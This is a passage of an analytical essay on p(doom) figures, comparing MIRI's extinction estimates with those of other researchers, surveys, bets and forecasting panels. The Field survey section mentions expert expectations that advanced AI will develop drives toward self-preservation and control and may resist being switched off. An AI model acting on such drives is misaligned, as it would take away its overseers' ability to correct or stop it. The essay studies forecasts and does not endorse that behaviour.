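His second complaint, that people with the same number may have very different models, also applies in reverse, since people with similar models may give different numbers. *In partial defence of p(doom)* puts the risk at around 80 percent, which sounds milder than MIRI's view. But the remaining 20 percent comes mostly from the chance that the US government stops everyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. If that chance accounts for 17 of the 20 percentage points, and such a policy always works, the risk without it is 0.80 / 0.83, or about 96 percent. The essay then differs from Soares mainly in giving a probability that the government succeeds.

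That writer finds the number useful for quickly learning where a stranger stands. In the writer's view, someone at an AI company who answers below 1 percent probably hasn't heard the arguments and needs to. If the answer is 80 percent, the person has already heard them, and the conversation can go straight to what people in that job should do. Between two people who know the subject well, the writer thinks p(doom) isn't very useful and would rather discuss how the world might survive.

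#### Whether numbers help anyone think

Yudkowsky also suspects that forcing intuitions into numbers this rough does some harm to a mind, and he says he doesn't do it to his own. He already held this view in 2008, when he advised people, in most cases, not to use non-numerical methods to produce what look like numerical probabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the 99.5 percent that Roose remembers, unless Yudkowsky didn't mean that figure literally.

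One commenter had often seen Yudkowsky take this position but had never read a full defence of it, and thought numbers did more good than harm. Numbers make a belief clearer and let people check whether several beliefs are consistent. Shlegeris's podcast answer is an example. He gave 30 percent for good alignment techniques as well as 50 percent for catastrophe, so a listener can work out that his reasons fit a figure of two-thirds about as well. A listener could not have done this if Shlegeris had only called good techniques "unlikely" and catastrophe "quite possible".

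Someone replying to that commenter compared a p(doom) to a summary statistic. The number is clear as far as it goes, but listeners can learn very little from it about the thinking behind it, which is what people need to exchange. This seems right about a p(doom) on its own, but the objection is weaker against a set of linked estimates like the ones Soares gave on Carlsmith's report, since those show where he and Carlsmith disagree and by how much.

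Yudkowsky also complains that most people lack the elementary training in calibration and prediction markets that would let them express such a number meaningfully. The LessWrong post recommended giving a range when a single figure would be more precise than one's knowledge, and argued that words like "probably" are worse than a range because people use them differently. When an interviewer asked Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, for his p(doom), he declined, saying that he was not confident in his answer and that asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. Yet Nanda had given Carlsmith an estimate of 9 percent for a question with six defined premises and a deadline, so his refusal applies to vague questions and quick answers rather than to all estimates.

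The last complaint is about social pressure. Yudkowsky thinks p(doom) works as a kind of astrological sign, which puts pressure on people when they should be thinking calmly about many separate questions and adding up the answers at the end. A user called 1a3orn, who also disliked the term, described one way this happens. People with high numbers hear that they should ignore anyone with a low one, and vice versa, so each group loses the members who might have disagreed with it. Defenders of the number didn't really dispute this. *In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that the term can make people unwilling to hold or share unusual beliefs, and says it isn't particularly worth spreading for that reason.

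### The question he would ask instead

Yudkowsky suggests that people trade answers to a different question: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" An answer such as "safety tests before release" or "a worldwide halt enforced by treaty" reveals a good deal about how dangerous someone thinks AI is and which remedies they trust. The LessWrong post also allows "nothing" as an answer.

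One commenter who tried to answer the question would settle for a permanent global halt, enforced by a military treaty between China and the United States, if general AI needs far more computing power than today's largest models. If a training run costing less than $50 million is enough, and the key ideas fit in a few papers, the commenter thought there may be no policy that works. The answer depends on what it takes to build general AI, which a p(doom) would not have shown. Another commenter had a similar experience in an argument about free speech, which made no progress until he proposed specific rules for social media. The two sides then quickly agreed.

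But 1a3orn objected that the question doesn't specify whose policy it means. It could be a treaty, American regulation, or a plan that somehow catches on among the top 20 people at the top 20 laboratories. Several partial measures might also work together even if none would work alone, though another commenter thought a package could count as one policy. 1a3orn's broader criticism was that any answer follows from a person's picture of how AI will develop, just as a p(doom) does, so the question still doesn't reveal the underlying disagreements. The question might be better for building a coalition, which seemed to 1a3orn to be MIRI's current aim.

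The phrase "necessary and sufficient" also causes problems. If either a treaty or a ban on advanced chips would prevent extinction, each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

The ambiguity that matters most here is in the word "prevent". One commenter couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky wanted a policy that leaves a 50, 10, 1 or 0 percent chance of extinction. Written out, the question asks for the weakest policy for which

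P(extinction, given the policy) ≤ *t*

and it doesn't give *t*. Other commenters proposed values for it. One would be satisfied when the risk from AI was no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. Another suggested the point at which preventing extinction by AI would no longer be civilisation's top priority, but a third doubted this, because Yudkowsky's fictional world of dath ilan handles the problem well and still seems to spend a large share of its resources on it. Someone also recalled Yudkowsky saying that he would take any solution with a risk of 50 percent or less, but could not find where he had said it.

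A person who wants 1 percent and a person who would accept 50 percent could agree on every fact and still recommend very different policies. The replacement question therefore still needs a probability, but it has the advantage of tying that probability to an action, as Yudkowsky demanded in his first complaint.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor are outside MIRI's circle but reach a similar conclusion for nearly opposite reasons. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that forecasts of this kind mislead governments. They asked readers to imagine the two of them predicting an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years. People would ask for evidence before acting on that number. But because most probabilities come from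 some grounded method, people tend to trust a risk with a number attached more than one described in words, even if the number has no basis.

Cosmos Institute gives a good example of a grounded probability. In 1662 John Graunt used London's parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six, and anyone with the same records could get the same result. Rare events can also have grounded probabilities if a reliable theory covers them, as physics does for the path of an asteroid. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, and there is no agreed theory for predicting it.

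The host of the podcast Doom Debates replied in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) that Narayanan and Kapoor had misunderstood Bayesian reasoning. On the Bayesian view, a probability measures how strongly someone should believe a claim given what they know, so it doesn't require a record of repeated cases. People and governments act on such beliefs all the time, whether or not they write them down.

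The reply shows that a person can sensibly have a probability for an event that has never happened, but not that a government should accept that person's number, which was the point of the example about aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the whole Bayesian account and still ask what evidence moved the forecaster to 80 percent.

How much an estimate's unreliability matters depends on the decision. On the simplest cost-benefit reasoning, a government should adopt a measure that would remove a risk when the probability of the harm exceeds the measure's cost divided by the size of the harm. An error in the probability matters only if it moves the estimate across that threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 10 percent risk over a few decades would make the issue a top priority for society. Carlsmith's reviewers gave estimates from 0.00002 percent to above 77 percent, which is a serious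 problem for a legislator who can't tell which of them to believe.

### Testing the difference between 95 and 99.5 percent

Forecasters earn trust in their numbers through calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 99 percent chance, about 99 in 100 of them happen. A guest in a Future of Life Institute interview pointed out that it's easy to be calibrated by giving everything 50 percent, and easy to sound precise by giving everything an extreme probability, but very difficult to manage both.

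If Soares's "at least 95 percent" and Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent are answers to the same question, the gap between them is a tenfold difference in the chance of survival. It would take many ordinary forecasts to distinguish these two levels of accuracy. A forecaster whose confident predictions come true 95 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of getting 20 in a row right, so a perfect score on 20 is weak evidence that her accuracy is higher than that. Her chance of getting 60 in a row right is less than 5 percent, compared with 74 percent for a forecaster who is right 99.5 percent of the time. It would therefore take about 60 comparable predictions without a miss to suggest that 95 percent is too low, and nobody has a record of that many about superintelligence.

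The outcome could not settle whether 95 or 99.5 percent is the better estimate either. A catastrophe is only 1.05 times as likely on the higher estimate as on the lower, so it would barely favour the higher one, and nobody would survive to compare them. If somebody built superintelligence and people survived, that would favour 95 percent over 99.5 by a factor of ten. But it would favour 5 percent over 95 by a factor of 19, so most observers would conclude that both pessimists had been wrong. If a treaty prevents anyone from building superintelligence, the estimates can't be tested, because they are conditional on someone building it.

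The remaining evidence is a forecaster's record on other questions. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* grants that Yudkowsky has probably thought about the risk for longer than anyone and originated many of the arguments. But it also describes dramatic predictions about technology, from each stage of his career, that look overconfident in hindsight, and it finds no obvious sign that he learned from them. The essay concludes that this record at least cancels out the reasons for deferring to him, though its writer later wanted either to defend that conclusion more explicitly or to drop it. A few striking predictions chosen by a critic are much weaker evidence than 60 scored ones. They give more reason to doubt the step from 95 to 99.5 percent than to think the danger is small.

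What could justify that step is an argument about error. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that MIRI's reasoning is sound, and that if it is sound nobody survives. All the hope then lies in the other 5 percent. To reach 99.5 percent, this person must think that humanity has only a one in ten chance even if the reasoning is wrong:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

Yudkowsky argued for something like this in "Death with Dignity". He expected to be wrong about many things, but thought that mistakes about a difficult new technology usually make it harder. If an engineer is fundamentally wrong about rockets, the rocket is more likely to explode sooner, and in a way nobody predicted, than to land on target with half the fuel. By contrast, someone who thinks a flaw in MIRI's reasoning would more likely mean that alignment is easier than it looks might put survival at 80 percent in that case. That gives a 4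 percent chance of survival overall, so this person can't put the probability of catastrophe above 96 percent without becoming surer of the reasoning.

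## Second-hand reports, a bet, and whether the figures rose after 2017

People at MIRI say they have grown more pessimistic, but their figures don't show clearly by how much. Most of the evidence from before 2020 is indirect: a newspaper's paraphrase, a director's remark about other people's views, a blog comment and a bet. The best comparison is between Soares's figures from 2021 and 2025, and more than half of the rise between them comes from a change in the question.

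### Early reports, mostly second-hand

The oldest percentage comes from Soares. The Financial Times reported in 2014, before he became MIRI's executive director, that he saw only a 5 percent chance of people programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. The figure probably appeared in Richard Waters's article about MIRI and others, which MIRI (2014) recommended to its readers that October. If catastrophe follows whenever those safeguards are missing, his estimate implies a 95 percent risk from advanced AI, close to what he told The Times almost eleven years later. But the wording is the newspaper's, and Bensinger, who cited it in 2022, noted that he was assuming it was accurate.

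Muehlhauser (2015) described a wider group in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, which corrected two popular articles by the blogger Tim Urban. Urban had portrayed the people warning about AI as nervous. Muehlhauser thought many of them were gloomier than that, and roughly 65 to 85 percent confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Others were more hopeful, including one researcher he knew who put the chance of a really good outcome at about 65 percent and still thought a 35 percent chance of extinction was well worth reducing.

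Muehlhauser published this on 20 May 2015, while he was MIRI's executive director. Two weeks earlier, he had announced in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* that he was leaving for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Soares took over on 1 June (*June 2015 Newsletter*). Muehlhauser would have known his staff's views well, but his range is for "many of" the people worried about AI, so it isn't a MIRI figure.

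Muehlhauser gave no number of his own. In a footnote from October 2017, after he left MIRI, he called his own models "pretty pessimistic" but said he gave substantial weight to the views of people who were often more optimistic, some of whom had thought about the problem for longer. Any overall probability of catastrophe from him would therefore have been lower than one based on his models alone.

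Rohin Shah, who did not work at MIRI, once wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if the median figure among its researchers was around 50 percent. He was explaining why some people called him an optimist, and added that even at 5 percent he would be on the pessimistic side at the Future of Humanity Institute. He also gave 5 percent on the podcast with Shlegeris in April 2020, so he probably made the guess around then. If he made it after the recording, he had just heard a MIRI researcher say 50 percent, which may have influenced him. The median of the five MIRI answers in Bensinger's 2021 survey was 70 percent.

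#### Yudkowsky's 2016 exchange with Bryan Caplan

In March 2016 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, asked on his blog why people who lose sleep over one disaster ignore all the others. Yudkowsky (2016) replied that for AI he had a causal model in which the default outcome was the destruction of everything humanity might have gained from the future. For things to go well, he would have to learn something new, perhaps that people had started to treat the problem very differently, that alignment was far easier than it looked, or that safety methods for weaker systems kept working on superhuman ones. But he also said that a good outcome "wouldn't be extremely surprising". People wouldn't usually say that about an event with a one in 200 chance, so his probability of catastrophe in 2016 was probably below the 99.5 percent that Roose remembers.

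Caplan (2016) wished that Yudkowsky had given an unconditional probability with a time frame. In a comment on 30 March, Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities matter, but he didn't give one. He said that nobody had good knowledge of when general AI would arrive. Judging by his plans, he seemed to expect it in 8 to 40 years (2024 to 2056), though he said this was partly because there was little he could do in less than eight.

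In the same comment he imagined an AI passing a strict Turing test, in which judges may probe any human ability that a one-hour conversation can test. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it were still going on two years later. This remark is mainly about speed, because a well-aligned superintelligence could also end life as we know it by making life much better, but people have since quoted it as evidence of how likely he thought doom was. His next sentence was bleaker: he would be pretty shocked if anyone got as far as such a test before the end of the world, because an AI would have to be strictly superhuman to pass as human.

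### The bet on the end of the world

In January 2017 Yudkowsky and Caplan bet on their disagreement (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if nonaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan had to pay first because Yudkowsky could not use the money if he won.

The bet's terms are narrower than most definitions of doom. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", even if AI systems have taken control of everything else. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an obedient AI to end the world. Yudkowsky wins if someone builds a general AI and releases it, believing this is a great idea, and everyone dies.

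It is tempting to read a probability off these stakes. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky gains $100 if AI ends the world and loses $100 if it doesn't, so the bet looks good to anyone who thinks doom by 2030 more than 50 percent likely. However, he has the use of Caplan's $100 for up to 13 years either way. Let *p* be his probability of doom before 2030, and *r* the yearly rate, after inflation, at which he discounts later money for reasons other than doom. The bet is worth taking if

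100 > (1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *r*)¹³

| Discount rate after inflation | Probability of doom by 2030 that makes the bet break even |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 50 percent |
| 2 percent | 35 percent |
| 4 percent | 17 percent |
| 5.5 percent | about 0 |

At a real interest rate of 5.5 percent, $100 grows to $200 in 13 years, so even someone certain that the world will survive would neither gain nor lose. Caplan therefore considered the wager mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent.

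The economist Scott Sumner raised a more damaging objection in the comments, asking how the bet differs from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Suppose Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at 3 percent above inflation. He would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and still nothing if the world had ended. The bank loan would then be the better deal whatever he thinks about AI. The table therefore applies only to someone who can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

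Yudkowsky's motives make the bet even less useful as evidence. He said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency, while Caplan kept winning his bets. He wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world, so he asked Caplan to bet on its survival. He said the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", but admitted that survival until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for.

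An older bet may reveal more. A commenter on Caplan's post reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in exchange for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligence and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should accept if he thinks the chance of both happening is below 1 percent. If he thought a nonaligned superintelligence was 50 percent likely, he would have to put the chance of surviving it below 2 percent. Discounting the $1,000 at 3 percent a year over 30 years raises that 2 percent limit to about 5 percent.

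The stakes were tiny and the only evidence for the bet is one commenter's account, but it suggests that Yudkowsky was already close to certain in 2008 that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy the world. If so, any later rise in his overall estimate came mostly from losing hope that people would align the first superintelligence or refrain from building it.

Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colbourn accepted the same terms he had given Yudkowsky. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 in 2026, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. This isn't a MIRI figure, but it shows how much the time left affects the probability a bet implies. Doubling money in less than four years requires a real return of at least 19 percent a year, so an ordinary bank loan would have been much cheaper for Colbourn. If he had no other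 way to borrow and discounted future money at 3 percent a year, he would need to put the probability of doom by 2030 at about 44 percent or more to break even.

Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, as he thinks people would if they took their own view seriously. The lack of borrowing is weak evidence that they don't believe their numbers. Someone who puts the chance of doom by 2030 at 50 percent still has even odds, by their own estimate, of having to repay the debt, and may have better uses for the time than spending money.

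### Bensinger's 2017 prediction

In September 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80 percent of the AI safety researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would assign a probability above 10 percent to the future permanently losing a drastic amount of its value because researchers failed to solve one or more technical safety problems. His prediction is easy to mistake for a MIRI estimate.

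The 80 percent is a share of researchers and the 10 percent is a threshold their estimates had to pass, so neither is a probability of catastrophe that anyone at MIRI gave. Bensinger based the prediction on conversations inside and outside MIRI. When he repeated it some years later, he said he didn't know his colleagues' current probabilities, though he thought they were more pessimistic than people elsewhere. The threshold may have come from another argument he was having in 2017, in which he had complained to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, about its estimate of a 1 to 10 percent risk of serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years.

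His 2021 survey provided a test of the prediction, since its question about insufficient safety research was close to the prediction's claim. According to *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, 19 respondents worked at one of the five organisations and did technical or strategic research, and 11 of them, or 58 percent, gave a probability above 10 percent. Among the technical safety researchers, 10 of 15, or 67 percent, did so. If 80 percent of all technical and strategic researchers at the five organisations had been above the threshold, a random sample of 19 would contain 11 or fewer only about 2 percent of the time. The respondents weren't a random sample, but the prediction did badly.

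The claim was less accurate outside MIRI. All five MIRI respondents were above the threshold, but only six of the other 14 (43 percent) were. Bensinger thought the miss partly reflected changes in the field since 2017 and also cast some doubt on his original claim. If he was right about those changes, researchers elsewhere had grown less worried while MIRI's leaders grew more worried.

### The dated figures in order

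| Date | Speaker | What the figure is for | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Soares, as paraphrased by the Financial Times | Advanced AI lacks sufficient safeguards | 95 percent |
| April 2020 | Shlegeris | "AI-induced existential risk", no deadline | 50 percent |
| May 2021 | Five MIRI researchers | Misalignment makes the future drastically worse, no deadline | 66 to 98 percent, median 70 |
| 2021 | Soares | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | at least 77 percent |
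| February 2025 | MIRI's research leadership | Extinction without an aggressive near-term policy response | "upward of 90%" |
| August 2025 | Soares | Extinction if current trends continue | at least 95 percent |
| 2026, as reported by Gioino | Soares | Humans are gone within ten years | more than 50 percent |

The table has no entry for 2017, so it can't show what has changed since that year. The last column rises from 50 percent in 2020 to 95 percent in 2025, but each row is for a different question, and the oldest figure is as high as any of the others. The table omits Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent because Roose didn't date the conversation.

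### Did the questions change?

Soares gave four of these figures, so his are the best test of whether the estimates rose. His 77 percent in 2021 allowed for the chance that nobody could build dangerous systems by 2070. If that chance is excluded, his 2021 answers imply about 90 percent, a fairer comparison with his later 95 percent. In log-odds, the rise from 77 to 95 percent is 2.5 bits, while the rise from 90 to 95 is only 1.1. Soares also thought his 2021 numbers were somewhat too low, so even the smaller rise may not mean he changed his mind.

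The same thing could have happened to the figures for MIRI as a group. A respondent who put the overall risk from misalignment at 70 percent in 2021 might also have seen a one in five chance that governments would prevent the catastrophe by halting development. Their estimate without a halt would already have been 0.70 / 0.80, or 87.5 percent, so they could have agreed to something close to "upward of 90%" in 2025 without becoming more pessimistic.

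The 2025 estimates are for extinction alone, while the 2021 questions were broader, so this change in wording should have lowered the later figures. The effect is probably small for Soares, who expects almost nobody to survive a misaligned superintelligence.

### Did the less pessimistic researchers leave?

Shlegeris, who gave the lowest known figure, later left MIRI and now runs Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In such a small group, a few departures like his could raise the average a good deal without anyone changing their mind. For example, the five survey responses averaged 80 percent, but without the three lowest (66, 70 and 70 percent) the average would have been 97 percent. The responses are anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether any of those three respondents left.

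Bensinger wrote in April 2022 that he didn't think the range of views at MIRI had changed much since his survey. He also said that the institute does not tell its researchers what probability of catastrophe to believe or require them to adopt the "Death with Dignity" attitude. His statements are evidence against the idea that many optimists had left by then. But once the institute turned to advocacy in 2023, people who still had hope for technical work may have had less reason to join or stay.

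A change in who speaks publicly could have the same effect as a change in staff. The 2021 survey gave the person who answered 66 percent the same weight as the one who answered 98 percent, whereas the 2025 figures come from Soares and from the research leadership as a group. One reader of the survey results on the EA Forum suspected that optimists had previously been more likely than pessimists to publish numbers. If that was true, the public figures would have risen once the pessimists spoke up, even with no change in views or staff.

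### Did people change their minds?

In April 2022, Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares had gradually gone from very pessimistic to even more pessimistic. Both men approved his description of how their views had developed before he posted it.

After giving his 2014 figure, Soares had at least one period when he put humanity's chance of success in double digits. A conference in Puerto Rico, probably the one in January 2015, had impressed him with its spirit of cooperation and with how well some important people seemed to understand the problem. He became more pessimistic again when the political situation got worse and he decided that those people understood less than he had thought. His later estimates of the risk are therefore higher than in his hopeful period, but may be no higher than in 2014.

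Yudkowsky's change of view appears only in his verbal remarks, not in numerical estimates. In 2016 he said a good outcome "wouldn't be extremely surprising", and in 2022 he joked that doubling humanity's chances would take them from zero to zero. Both remarks are imprecise, but they describe nearly the same outcome, and it's hard to reconcile them with a single probability. MIRI's 2017 research push largely failed in the years between the two remarks.

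Discussing the change of leadership that MIRI made official in June 2023, Malo Bourgon said that the situation had felt increasingly dire to most people at the institute over the previous few years. He added that Yudkowsky and Soares had lost hope in their favorite research directions and had found no others that gave them much hope. His account suggests that the less pessimistic staff also became more worried, though he gave no numbers.

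Growing pessimism about research doesn't have to raise the overall probability of catastrophe. When MIRI revived its newsletter after the 2024 strategy update, it said that it had become "increasingly pessimistic" that anyone would solve alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development. Suppose someone used to see a 90 percent risk without such an agreement and a 2 percent chance of getting one, and now puts these at 95 and 15 percent. If an agreement always prevents the catastrophe, then:

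before: 0.98 × 0.90 ≈ 0.88

now: 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

This person is gloomier about alignment and would give an interviewer a higher conditional figure, but their unconditional estimate has fallen by seven points.

Some of the change may also be in how openly people talk. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky had written "Death with Dignity" partly because he and Soares had come to believe more candid conversations would improve humanity's chances. People who believe this will sound more pessimistic even if their probabilities stay the same. But candour can't explain why Soares's estimate went from 5 percent to double digits and back, or why he and Yudkowsky gave up on research they had once found promising.

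The most direct way to measure the change would be to ask the five MIRI respondents the same two questions again. A reader of the 2021 results asked Bensinger whether he or MIRI planned more such surveys, and he said the survey was a one-off.

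## How other researchers' estimates compare

Nobody has put Bensinger's two questions to MIRI's staff again, but a wider group answered a similar question in February 2026. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent, with half of the answers between 14 and 50 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine people (15 percent) said 70 percent or more. The organisers did not publish the share of answers above 90 percent.

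The question doesn't mention AI, so respondents could also count a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. That should have made their answers higher than if the question had covered only AI, as the forecasts by MIRI's staff do. Even so, the median is about 25 percent, compared with the 77 percent that Soares gave in 2021 for power-seeking AI alone, and his forecast had a deadline 30 years earlier.

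Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" means. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment would not necessarily make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. So two people who both answered 25 percent may have been worried about quite different futures.

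The median is probably higher than it would be among AI researchers in general, because people who consider the risk negligible rarely go to a summit about it. The organisers did not publish affiliations, and it is unclear how many MIRI staff took part, if any.

### AI researchers and forecasting panels

The best-known survey of AI researchers in general is now three years old. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Each person who reached the extinction question got one of three versions, chosen at random:

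| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5 percent | 16 percent |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10 percent | 19 percent |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5 percent | 14 percent |

The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in disaster. The 2022 survey had the same problem. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no one contradicted themselves. But the answers are evidently too rough to distinguish 5 percent from 10, although they are precise enough to distinguish either from 95. On a related question, about the long-run effects of AI that can do everything humans can, only one respondent in ten gave a probability of 25 percent or more to "extremely bad" outcomes.

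Critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitation did not mention risk, and that 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it. People who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as the whole group, 5 percent. Some of these answers may not be beliefs at all. A researcher who distrusts abstract arguments may never have considered extinction a real possibility, and may write 5 percent only to answer the question.

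To investigate what explains such estimates, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters. Experts in one see AI as a tool that its users can switch off if it misbehaves, while those in the other expect advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Academics averaged 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3 for the statement that we can always turn AI systems off, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

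The least worried experts in Field's survey were the least familiar with the ideas behind the worry. Sixty-three percent of all respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it. The term refers to MIRI's point that having resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Field infers that teaching the concepts would help, but the causation could run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. His sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, the median estimate among people who had hardly thought about the subject was the same as everyone else's.

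The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports May and June 2026 forecasts from a newer panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters. They estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years. The median expert puts this at 2 percent if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10 percent if progress is so rapid that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by then.

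Of the scenarios in these surveys, the rapid one is closest to the condition in MIRI's estimates, that somebody builds superintelligence soon. If AI killed everyone within a few years, it would also have killed more than a tenth of humanity, so the median expert's probability of sudden extinction can't be above 10 percent. Soares said "at least 95", which is at least 7.4 bits higher in log odds. But a takeover that killed less than a tenth of humanity would not count toward the panel's figure, so the experts may be more worried about losing control than the 10 percent suggests.

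### Paul Christiano's 11, 22 and 46 percent

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, published separate probabilities for several events because people kept confusing them. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces the breakdown. The last column of the table compares each figure with Soares's 95 percent estimate for extinction.

| Event | Christiano's figure | Distance from 95 percent, in bits |
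|---|---|---|
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11 percent | 7.3 |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause | 20 percent | 6.2 |
| AI takes over | 22 percent | 6.1 |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46 percent | 4.5 |

He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete. The 22 percent consists of 15 percent for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7 percent for a takeover by the even smarter systems that those systems build. He reached 46 percent by adding 9 percent for most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war, and 15 percent for other permanent mistakes made while technology changes very fast. His examples of such mistakes were a lasting dystopia, unwise commitments, and people driving themselves crazy.

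Christiano's estimate rises from 22 to 46 percent when the event widens from AI takeover to any irreversible failure, though his view of AI stays the same. The closest match for a MIRI estimate of extinction is his 11 percent for most humans dying because of AI takeover. Even that is too high for a fair comparison, because "most humans" meant more than half, and Christiano thought AI systems might well care about humans a little, enough to leave many of them alive. Comparing MIRI's 95 percent with his 46 percent instead of his 11 percent understates the disagreement by nearly three bits in log-odds.

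*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at over 95 percent and Christiano at 46 percent. It warns that definitions of doom vary, but its entries don't include the definition each person used. Informed readers can be misled too. One commenter on Christiano's post, whose own estimate was 80 to 90 percent, had thought Christiano's was nearer 20 percent and concluded that their views were closer than expected. But Christiano's estimate for takeover specifically was still near 20 percent.

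Older lists give lower estimates for Christiano than his 46 percent from April 2023, but the difference doesn't show that he became much more pessimistic. Aird's (2020) database of published estimates gives about 10 percent, from a 2019 interview in which Christiano called the figure "kind of a random number". That figure was for how much a narrow kind of alignment failure reduces the expected value of the future, so it is much more comparable to his 15 or 22 percent than to the 46. The list that SSC Podcast released in March 2023 gives 10 to 20 percent. Christiano also warned that he might say 50 percent one day and 33 or 66 the next.

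The conditions need matching as well as the events. Christiano's figures assume that people will do their best to avoid disaster, while Soares's 95 percent assumes that current trends continue. Pressed in the comments, Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at about 50 percent if nobody makes any effort to prevent it, compared with his usual 15. He doubted that such a world was even a coherent thing to imagine. If most humans die in half of these takeovers, as in his main estimate, the result is:

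0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

Even if nobody tried to prevent an AI takeover, which is a harsher assumption than Soares's, Christiano's figures imply about a 25 percent chance of one that kills most people. The gap with Soares is then 5.8 bits, which is smaller than the 7.3 bits in the first row of the table but larger than the 4.5 bits you would get from a list of names and numbers.

### Figures from 2025 and 2026

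| Speaker | Date | Event | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | July 2026 | Catastrophe in which AI systems take control | 70 percent |
| Buck Shlegeris, former MIRI researcher | 2026 | AI takeover in the next ten years | about 35 percent |
| Evan Hubinger, former MIRI researcher | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within the next decade | over 10 percent |
| Rohin Shah | December 2025 | Catastrophic misalignment | no number |

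Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the estimate closest to MIRI's, at 70 percent. Hamamoto (2026), in *Don't misread what the 70% means*, points out that Kokotajlo corrected himself during a podcast interview, The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), and said that extinction was only one possibility within the 70 percent. The interview's description nevertheless gave 70 percent as the chance that AI "leads to human extinction". In his review of Carlsmith's report, Kokotajlo had given 65 percent for a similar event by 2070, so his estimate has changed little.

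Kokotajlo also gives a conditional figure. His group proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China, called Plan A, that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that he sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even then, and that his group puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent. If the 70 percent covers the same event and averages over worlds with and without the plan, the risk without it, *x*, follows from:

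0.70 = *p* × 0.15 + (1 − *p*) × *x*

If *p* is 5 percent, *x* is about 73 percent, and if *p* is 20 percent, *x* is about 84 percent. Kokotajlo's estimate is therefore closer to Soares's than the 70 percent suggests when both assume no such deal, but it still implies a chance of survival at least three times as high.

Shlegeris gave 50 percent in 2020, when he worked at MIRI. His 35 percent in 2026 isn't a sign of growing optimism, because the new figure covers only ten years and the old one had no deadline. He also said that he mostly agreed with another researcher's estimate that a takeover has about a 25 percent chance of leading to human extinction within the following 300 years. Together these imply:

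0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

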